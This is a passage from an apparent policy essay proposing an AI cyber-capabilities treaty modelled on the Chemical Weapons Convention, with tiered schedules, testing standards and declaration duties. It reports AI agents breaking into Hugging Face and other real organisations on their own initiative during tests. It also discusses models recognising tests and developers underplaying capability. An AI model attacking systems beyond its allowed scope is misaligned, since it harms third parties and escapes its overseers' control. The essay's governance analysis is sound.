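For computers, the obvious equivalent of a permitted purpose is permission from the system's owner. A criminal's break-in at a bank may look the same as one by a security firm the bank hired. But the firm will have a contract that names the systems and the dates, which is better evidence of purpose than many chemical companies could produce. Inspectors could also check quantity. A firm with contracts to test 40 networks has a use for a few hundred agents. If it were running 20,000 against addresses that appear in none of its contracts, it would have to explain why.

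Government hacking is a harder case because states have not agreed to stop spying on each other's computers. The Convention's members had agreed to give up poison gas, so they could leave it off the list of permitted military purposes. A cyber treaty that permitted espionage would excuse many of the break-ins that other members most want to prevent. Negotiators could limit the treaty to agents that damage systems or steal for profit, but an agent used for spying differs from one used for sabotage only in its last step.

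The purpose test is unclear when an agent attacks on its own initiative. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company was testing their abilities, which any plausible treaty would permit. The Convention's test depends on what a person intends, since chemicals have no intentions. If only human intentions count, the attack was an accident, like a leak from a factory, and the agents were never weapons. If the agents' own aims counted instead, OpenAI's lawful testing would have become possession of a weapon partway through, without a decision by anyone at the company.

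A US export rule on hacking tools suggests a middle position between these readings. It withdraws an exemption from exporters who know, or have "reason to know", that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI staff had seen the same kind of behaviour in late June and let the run continue, so the company would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to expect more. This standard would probably not have covered Anthropic's cases, because nobody knew the models had an internet connection. A treaty would need a separate duty to contain agents during tests, which a company could breach without intending harm.

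### What the list could name

The Convention lists substances. An AI treaty could list model weights, training compute, capabilities measured by testers, complete agents with their tools, or the ways people get access to them, but each choice would miss something different.

A schedule that listed specific model weights would be the most exact. Software can reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. But changing one weight out of a trillion changes the fingerprint completely while the model behaves as before. Storing every weight with fewer digits also changes the fingerprint. The chemical schedules avoid this problem by listing families of chemicals, but nobody knows how to write a formula for the family of weights that give a model the ability to hack. Fingerprints would still help track models whose owners have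 declared them honestly.

Training compute has the advantage that developers know it in advance, because they have to plan and pay for it. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example, which needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Two kinds of model would get past the threshold:

- *Models trained with better methods.* If improvements halved the compute needed for the same ability every year, a developer could match this model after three years with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold.
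- *Distilled models*, which learn by imitating a larger model's answers. Suppose the large model writes a trillion tokens of answers, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a model with 10 billion weights then trains on them, which takes another 6 × 10²². The total is about 2 percent of the original training. The small model will probably be weaker, but it may have learned enough to break into a poorly defended company.

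A compute threshold would also cover large models that have never learned to hack, so it is a poor measure of danger. But it is a reasonable counterpart to the class of unlisted organic chemicals, because it identifies which developers have the means to make something dangerous.

Measured ability is the closest equivalent to a chemical's toxicity, and a list based on it would apply equally to large and small models. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a developer that wants a low tier has a reason not to try hard. Testers also need a trained model, and someone may copy the weights before they finish.

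The whole agent breaks into a network, so listing agents with their tools would describe the danger most accurately. But an operator can take an agent apart before an inspection and put it back together in minutes. The Convention treats each component of a chemical weapon as a weapon, even when it is stored separately, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. However, shells and bombs count only if they were designed specifically to release poison, and an agent's command line and web browser would fail that test.

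Rules on access would cover who may use a model and with what safeguards. They suit a company that sells access to a model on its own servers and can check its customers. They do nothing about stolen or published weights, or about models that a company uses only internally.

Measured ability looks like the best basis for the tiers. Training compute would determine who has to submit to testing, and the number of agents would determine how much attention their operator gets. Tiers based on ability would still include defenders' models, and governments have already had trouble with a definition of hacking software so broad that it also covered defenders' tools.

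### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. It cannot bind its members, who apply its lists through their own laws. After the Arab Spring, activists showed that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how Britain and France persuaded the other members in 2013 to add "intrusion software" to the list. The controls would require a government licence for each sale rather than ban sales outright.

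The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and then either extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Its drafters knew this was broad, and they left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead controlled the products that create, deliver or operate it, and the technology for developing it. These controls covered the kits that companies sell to police and spies, and also much of what researchers use to prove that a security flaw is real.

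The trouble became obvious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft American version (BIS, 2015). It applied to products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own network, and it had no exception for research. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, objected that the definition also covered ordinary protective software, which changes how other programs run to protect them. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording vague and expected it to damage American cyber defence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that an academic's demonstration of a flaw differs from an exploit for sale only in having no price, and that both require the same tools. EFF also noted that Britain's version was not meant to control exploits themselves.

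The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. American negotiators failed to narrow the international wording in December 2016 but succeeded a year later, with technical experts from the security industry on the team. The new text exempts technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that makes updates with the owner's permission. It also refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the old phrase about software that operates or communicates with it. Hinck doubted that these changes were enough, because legitimate tools with other uses might still fit the definition.

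By early 2022 the United States had a rule in place. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that most exports to banks, insurers and hospitals need no licence, while sales to many governments require one. That exemption does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. Officials took nine years to reach something close to the purpose test that the Convention's negotiators started with.

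The American rule exempts anything that its author has published. This is sensible for research papers and free security tools, but the same exemption in an AI treaty would cover every open-weight model. The episode is also stronger evidence against licences than against lists. A licence requirement makes a researcher wait for permission before warning a foreign manufacturer about a flaw, when a delay of days may matter. A yearly report on which models a company holds would not delay these warnings. Security researchers would still have reason to distrust the definition, and the 2017 negotiations suggest that they should help write it.

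### An illustrative schedule in three tiers

The following schedule illustrates how the chemical rules might be adapted to cyber capabilities. Its numbers are invented, and no government has proposed it. Testers would switch off each model's safeguards before assigning the model to a tier, because anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
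| 1 | Agents that someone built or altered for attack and that have little other use, such as one trained to spread between strangers' machines and disable them | Owners may keep them only at declared sites, all open to inspection |
| 2 | Models that can carry out a whole break-in on a defended practice network without human help, but also have wide civilian uses | Developers declare every model and admit inspectors; other operators declare above 100 agents at once and admit inspectors above 1,000 |
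| 3 | Models that can manage single steps, such as exploiting a published weakness, and that many companies use | Developers declare; other operators have no duties |
| Untested | Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers register it and have it tested |

The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face would probably belong in Tier 2, so OpenAI would have had to declare it. Like the pen factory with its 800 kilograms, Hugging Face would have no duties for using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack if that use fell in Tier 3, or in Tier 2 with fewer than 100 agents. A criminal with one server would also be under the threshold and would not have to expect an inspection, but the purpose test would still make the criminal's agent illegal.

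The schedule fits AI less well than chemicals in two respects. Quantity is a weaker guide to harm, because a kilogram of thiodiglycol cannot do the damage of 10 tonnes, whereas a single agent might break into a ministry's computers. The more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from useful ones. Chemical schedules work because industry often has little need for the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin. But the AI models that are best at breaking into computers also tend to be the best at writing and repairing software, so almost every leading commercial model would end up in Tier 2. Tier 1 would contain mainly the agents of armed forces and spy agencies, which are the least likely to declare them.

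Negotiators could instead put every model above some level of ability in Tier 1, however useful it was. The chemical guidelines allow this kind of judgement because they don't require a chemical to meet every criterion. But developers would face rules meant for nerve agents on their most valuable products, and more ordinary products would fall into Tier 1 as models improved. It seems more workable to keep general models in Tier 2 and make that tier's duties stricter as the models become more capable.

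The schedule also needs a counterpart to the mixture rule, because most models in use are altered versions of others. The Convention's principle of asking how easily someone could recover the dangerous chemical transfers surprisingly well. In the illustration, the rule would have three parts:

- *Copies.* A copy stays in the tier of the original, including a compressed copy whose weights have fewer digits.
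- *Fine-tuned models*, which a developer has trained further for some task. These also stay in the tier of the original unless tests show that the ability has gone and that restoring it would take more than 1 percent of the original training compute. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that is 1.2 × 10²³.
- *Distilled models.* A developer that trains a model on the answers of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 model must have the new model tested, whatever its size. The result alone decides its tier.

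The rule for distilled models deliberately has no equivalent of the 30 percent limit. The amount of a dangerous ingredient in a chemical mixture is proportional to its concentration, but a model can learn a skill from a small, well-chosen part of its training text. A developer could therefore stay under any percentage limit and still pass on the ability.

Further training can also make a model more dangerous than the one it started from, whereas dilution never makes a chemical stronger. Someone could turn a Tier 3 model into a Tier 2 model by training it on thousands of successful break-ins. The rule would therefore have to require a new test after any further training aimed at hacking. Honest companies could comply fairly easily, but the requirement would be nearly unenforceable for open-weight models, because anyone with a few servers can do the training in private.

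### Changing the lists

Governments can change the chemical lists more easily than the treaty itself. To amend the treaty's articles, a majority of all members must vote in favour at a special conference, with none against, and every member that voted for the amendment must then ratify it. Article XV sets out a shorter procedure for changing the lists. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If a member objects, the next Conference of the States Parties can approve the change by a two-thirds majority.

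Even without objections, this process takes about a year if everyone uses the full time allowed. If a member had proposed a new entry on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the entry would have taken effect around mid-July 2027.

Members first changed the lists only after novichok agents had become notorious. Soviet chemists had developed these poisons decades earlier, and attackers used one in England in March 2018 to try to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal. In late 2019 the members added to Schedule 1 two families of novichok agents, one individual novichok, and two families of carbamates, another group of nerve poisons. According to NTI, the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and 23 years after the treaty took effect. Novichok weapons had always been illegal under the purpose test, but the change added duties to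 declare the chemicals and admit inspectors. It also made 84 more of the chemicals in the OPCW's handbook subject to Schedule 1 rules.

AI may also make the chemical schedules harder to keep current, since it could make new poisons easier to design. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of its scientific advisers reported that AI can help the organisation anticipate new chemicals of concern that the schedules may not explicitly cover. The advisers concluded that no single review could remain sufficient at the current pace of change, and recommended continued monitoring through staff assessments and expert meetings.

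Tiers based on ability would spare an AI treaty many such amendments. Members would still have to update the tests as defences improved, and the compute threshold as training became more efficient. They could let a standing technical committee make these changes within weeks, though governments rarely let a committee increase their obligations without a chance to object. Shorter deadlines alone would probably achieve little. The members of the chemical treaty took nine years to agree on percentages for mixtures of toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, and they spent most of that time negotiating after the scientists had finished their work.

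## Testing which tier a model belongs to

Chemists can place a substance on the right schedule from a few drops. In the usual method, an instrument separates the sample into its components, breaks each one into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. The laboratory then compares the pattern of masses with a reference library. The OPCW sends samples from its investigations to at least two designated laboratories, and if both report sarin, the chemists' effort is not in question. It checks the laboratories by having them identify chemicals hidden in prepared samples.

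Testers cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so they have to give it tasks and see how far it gets. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure may mean only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A laboratory that finds no sarin in a sample can state the smallest amount it would have detected, but nobody knows how to state a similar limit for hacking ability.

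### From a set of tasks to a score

Testers first choose tasks that match the tier's definition. The simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to defeat some protection to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises test skills in isolation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines, so it also builds cyber ranges, practice networks laid out like a company's. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

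The designers of a range must decide how an intruder could get in. If they plant weaknesses, they know that a solution exists, but they test only for attacks they thought of. If they plant none, a success is stronger evidence of the model's ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks that ability, because there may have been no way in. The designers also decide where the model starts and whether anybody defends the network. The ranges that AISI used in the spring of 2026 were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside the network.

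Testers also have to seal the range off from the internet. AISI left the connection on as standard in the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted on the live internet, but it no longer does so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs affected real people and organisations. Sealing the range makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would look things up online.

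Next, the testers give the model tools and a budget that limits tokens, hours or the number of agents working together. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens a run on its capture-the-flag tasks. Testers also switch off the safeguards. Specialists call this elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, extra training and computing time to draw out what a model can do.

A model's output is partly random, so it may break in on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. They also need strict scoring rules, like those of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 869 challenges, each built around a known software flaw that the model must turn into a working exploit against a remote machine. The flag, a secret string that the model retrieves to prove it broke in,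 is new each time, so the model can't have memorised it. A second AI checks that the model used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut, and near misses get no credit.

### What the 2026 tests found

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review, with no planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

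EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

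Thesis9 adds two reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Both matter because Tier 2 of the illustrative schedule begins with a whole break-in on a *defended* practice network. By that definition, Zero Energy doesn't settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in Tier 2. The July attack on Hugging Face, a working company with its own monitoring, is better evidence that models of this class belong there.

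Progress over the year was fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A newer version soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Zero Energy was supposed to be the harder replacement.

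Developers and their contractors run larger sets of shorter tasks. The table lists some of these alongside Zero Energy. The ExploitGym percentages come from *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's overview of that model, and the last row comes from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Test | Task | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
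| Zero Energy | Break into a simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 at least once | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6 of 10 at least once |
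| CVE Rediscovery | Find 1,829 published flaws again | Claude Mythos 5.2: 89.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 81.3% |

OpenAI's experts also tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened with extra protections. They gave the model the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some protections found in the version people use, and the model needed another 12 hours to defeat that version. On the operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

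Irregular, a security company that tested the same model for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two testers used different targets and may have used different budgets. In one of Irregular's tests, the model successfully attacked a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains damage, was switched off, so the exploit alone would not take over a browser in normal use. Two competent testers thus reached different conclusions about whether the model can breach hardened targets, and OpenAI's own top tier depends on the answer.

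### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High because it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks of this kind. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical.

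These conditions are fairly close to Tier 2, but an inspector could not apply them as written. The experts' published successes cover one browser and one operating system, and the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI had to use its own judgement, and in this case it decided against its commercial interest, but a treaty could not rely on every developer to do the same.

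Anthropic instead offers the same model with two levels of access, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block high-risk requests, such as those to write exploits, and pass them to an older model. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. The illustrative schedule would put Fable and Mythos in the same tier because it tests models with their safeguards off.

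Anthropic reports cyber results separately from the risk areas in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Even in those areas, it can be hard for outsiders to tell where the thresholds are. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what score in biology would have triggered the next threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but that supports trusting the people who made them more than the method they used.

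The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the harm expected at a severe scale. Google also set a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. The main threshold could catch a model that never completes a break-in by itself but makes a mediocre criminal much more effective, which OpenAI's Critical conditions would miss. But measuring help requires an estimate of what criminals would have managed without it, and tests on practice networks can't provide that estimate.

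### Bigger budgets and better tools

In August, OpenAI stated that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. That bound applies only to the tools and number of attempts used in the test, and the number of attempts alone can change a model's score substantially. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 55.9 percent of problems on the first try and 68.7 percent within four tries. If the threshold between two tiers were 60 percent, the model's tier would depend on how many tries the test allowed.

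A model given four tries at each problem solves much less than it would if the tries were independent, because it tends to fail again on problems it has already failed. If they were independent, a model with a 55.9 percent chance on each try would solve 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96 percent, of the problems within four tries. Testers therefore can't calculate a score for a large budget from a score for a small one, and have to run the large test.

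The scoring method makes a similar difference. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. Whether it can solve a scenario at least once matters to an attacker who can retry after each failure, while the average success rate matters more if a single failure would get the attacker noticed.

Tools also improve after a model's release. Unlike a chemical, a model can move into a higher tier without itself changing, because a better program for coordinating agents can make the same weights more capable. The model's name also may not identify which version the testers examined. Epoch AI, a research group, says people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview's abilities had been exaggerated partly because some of them were discussing an earlier version.

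### Old tests and uneven skills

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly learned the answers. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 flaws made public after the model's training data ended. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent. Stricter marking may explain some of the drop, since the first set gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the second in terms of complete exploits.

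A perfect score also can't show how much better the next model is. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which hid a real gap in the ability to write exploits. Scores on CVE Rediscovery may already be near the maximum too. The flaws it tests for are also all public, so Mythos 5.2 may have got some of its 89.6 percent from memory. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, which memory can't easily explain.

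New tests quickly become outdated. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then in February revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. It reports that two new models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, which is about how long the chemical treaty's members need to add an entry to a schedule.

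A model's skills are also uneven. In Irregular's short exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52 percent of the time at evading detection. If a break-in needs all three skills in turn, the model's chance of completing it alone is 52 percent, well below its average score of 84 percent. But a criminal who is good at hiding could take over the part the model does badly, and together they could succeed more often than the average suggests. Tiers should therefore depend on success at the whole break-in for models that act alone, and on the separate skills for models that help people.

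This weakness also matters for Zero Energy, because nobody was monitoring the range and so it didn't test what may be the model's weakest skill. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether a score reflects what they would do elsewhere.

### A score of 45 and a line at 50

Even a fresh, well-designed test leaves plain sampling error. Suppose Tier 2 starts at 50 percent on a set of 100 tasks and a model solves 45. It appears to belong in Tier 3. But the 100 tasks are a sample of all those the testers might have set, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is

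√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The 95 percent interval around the model's score of 45 percent runs from roughly 35 to 55 percent. The line between tiers falls inside that interval, so the test cannot show which tier the model belongs to. If the model still scored 45 percent on a longer test, the testers would need about 380 tasks before the interval excluded the line.

The calculation treats the tasks as independent, which they often aren't. If the 100 tasks came in 20 families of five, and the model always solved all of a family or none of it, the test would give only as much information as 20 independent tasks. The interval would then run from about 23 to 67 percent. Repeating the same tasks averages out the luck of single attempts but doesn't make the tasks independent.

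Results on ranges are the most uncertain, because each range is really one large task. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about a quarter of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is much stronger evidence. It is consistent with a true success rate no lower than about 74 percent, though only on that one network.

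A precise test can still put a model in the wrong tier if the threshold is badly set. Because ExploitGym has 869 challenges, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4 percent has a confidence interval of only about 39 to 46 percent. A 50 percent threshold would have put it clearly in the lower tier, although OpenAI considers it capable of attacking hardened systems on its own. Members would have to set each threshold by testing models whose abilities they already knew from other evidence, because a round number is otherwise arbitrary.

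### What a treaty could require

Members could allow for sampling error by keeping a model in the higher tier unless its whole confidence interval lay below the line. In the example, a model would have to score 40 or less out of 100, or 180 or less out of 400, to reach Tier 3. A model exactly on the line would be placed in the lower tier only about 3 percent of the time. However, a weaker model with a true rate of 45 percent would be placed in the higher tier about four times in five on the 100-task test, so its developer would have good reason to pay for the 400-task test. Running costs need not be an obstacle, since 12 runs at the price of the quickest Zero Energy attempt would cost about $600. Writing hundreds of good tasks probably costs far more.

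Repeat tests help only if all the results count. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent will score below a line set at 50 percent, with no margin, on about 13 percent of 100-task tests. A developer that could take five tests with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score would have about an even chance of getting the model into the wrong tier. The treaty would have to make developers register each test in advance and report every result.

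An agreed elicitation standard would fix the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. A single computing budget would soon be out of date, so it would be better to test at several, say 10 million, 50 million and 250 million tokens a run, and look at the trend. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, testers should assume that the model can do more than the test showed.

Two further ideas come from the chemical laboratories. Two teams could test each model separately, and the higher genuine score would decide the tier, because one team's failure doesn't disprove another's success. The treaty body could check the teams by giving each a reference model of known ability, as the OPCW checks laboratories with prepared samples. A team that drew out too little of that ability would lose its licence to test.

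Developers choose who tests their unreleased models. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). An agreed standard would do little good if a company could turn away the team most likely to find a high score, so the treaty would have to give testers a right of access.

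Members could also treat a model as belonging to the higher tier until tests showed otherwise. OpenAI did something similar in August, when early results on GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its controls, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. This presumption would protect the weights from theft during testing, when they might otherwise be lightly guarded. It would add little burden for the leading developers, because their models would almost certainly end up in Tier 2 anyway. The burden would be greater for small companies with large but harmless models, such as one built for translation, so their models should be tested first.

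Results would need to expire, perhaps after six months, so that testers could retest old models with new tools. If a model moved to a higher tier, a company running it on its own servers could take on stricter duties, but a company that had published the weights could not recall the copies.

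## What companies and states would have to declare

Testers can examine a model only if they know it exists. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors learn from members' declarations where to go and what they should find there.

### From the factory to The Hague

A chemical company reports to its own government, which reports to the OPCW twice a year. By the end of March, governments declare what their plants did in the previous calendar year. In the autumn, they declare what the plants expect to do in the next one, at least 90 days before that year begins for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. If a Schedule 2 plant then adds to its plans, its government must report the change at least five days before the work starts.

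The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how chemical declarations work in Britain. The law requires companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it asks for. Officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, which enter their figures in an online database. For 2024, one organisation filed a full report on Schedule 1 chemicals, nine on Schedule 2, none on Schedule 3 and 66 on unlisted organic chemicals. Britain sent these reports to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, and filed its plans for 2026 more than five weeks early.

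Far more organisations (253) reported amounts below the treaty's thresholds. Britain collects figures on even the smallest quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and reports them to the OPCW as national totals. If the pen factory that uses 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year were British, those totals would include its use, although the OPCW does not require a separate report on the factory.

National totals let the OPCW check trade. Suppose one country reports exporting 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which reports importing 35. The 25-tonne gap is far above the one-tonne threshold for this chemical, so the OPCW asks both governments to explain it. The explanation is often innocent. A ship may have left in December and arrived in January, or the buyer's government may ignore small purchases that Britain would count. But a government that wants to hide an import has to persuade the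 exporting government to falsify its figures too. The check works only for trade, because nobody abroad has a record of what a country makes and uses at home.

Filing is patchier elsewhere than in Britain. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 members reported activity for 2024, 21 of them late. Belgium missed the deadline by a day, and Kuwait by almost a year. Another 11 members filed to say they had nothing to declare. The list of filings doesn't show whether the remaining 92 had nothing to declare or neglected to file.

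Whether a state files on time is also a poor guide to whether its declarations are honest. Russia, which has used novichok agents against its opponents, filed all its declarations for 2024 on 11 March 2025, almost three weeks early.

### What an AI developer would report

An AI treaty could use the same chain, with developers reporting to a national authority and governments reporting to an international body, but it would need a faster timetable. On the chemical timetable, a model trained in January 2026 would first appear in an annual report at the end of March 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would have doubled three times by then. Developers would have to register large training runs before starting them, report test results within weeks and report incidents within days. The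 illustrative contents below assume this faster timetable. How well each item can be checked depends largely on whether somebody else holds a record that could expose a false report, as a trading partner does for chemicals.

*Large training runs.* Before a run, the developer would report the site, the dates, the number of chips and the expected FLOP. Afterwards, it would report the actual figures. If it rents the chips, the cloud company's bill is a good second record. Several of the largest developers own their data centres, so for them the best outside record may be the electricity bill. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips trained a model in about five weeks. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses about 12 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared half of the run would have 6 gigawatt-hours to explain. It could claim that it had used them to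 answer customers' questions. Electricity readings could not disprove this, so inspectors would have to compare the claim with the developer's sales.

There is no second record to check declared test results against unless the treaty has another team test the same model. Even then, a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating, since OpenAI's own experts and Irregular reached different conclusions about hardened targets without anyone suspecting dishonesty.

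*Where copies of the weights are held.* When a developer lets a cloud company host its model, both companies could report the transfer. This would work well for copies that both want to declare, but a stolen copy would be in neither report. Network logs might show the theft, but a one-terabyte file takes only 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a patient thief could spread the theft over months.

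*Who gets unrestricted cyber access.* This item most resembles chemical trade, because each sale has a buyer whose government can also report it. Suppose an American developer reports giving 40 British organisations access to a model without its cyber safeguards, and Britain's authority counts 37. The two governments can then look for the other three, which may have bought access through a reseller, as Iran and Iraq obtained thiodiglycol through middlemen. Spy agencies would probably insist on leaving their own access out of both counts.

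*Incidents.* When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may have a record. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But victims don't always notice, and Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 came to light only through Anthropic's own records. Internal warnings are even harder for outsiders to detect. Only OpenAI had a record of the alert in late June, so a treaty that relied on victims' reports would have missed it.

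Access and incidents that reach a victim, two of the five items, therefore naturally have a second record. Training runs have one when the developer rents its computers. For the rest, a treaty would depend on honest reporting until inspectors arrived.

### Reporting laws for AI

Some of these duties already exist in national or regional law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.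 New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Training threshold | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
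| New York (from 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. A company with a turnover of $30 billion could owe the EU $900 million for a breach, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million.

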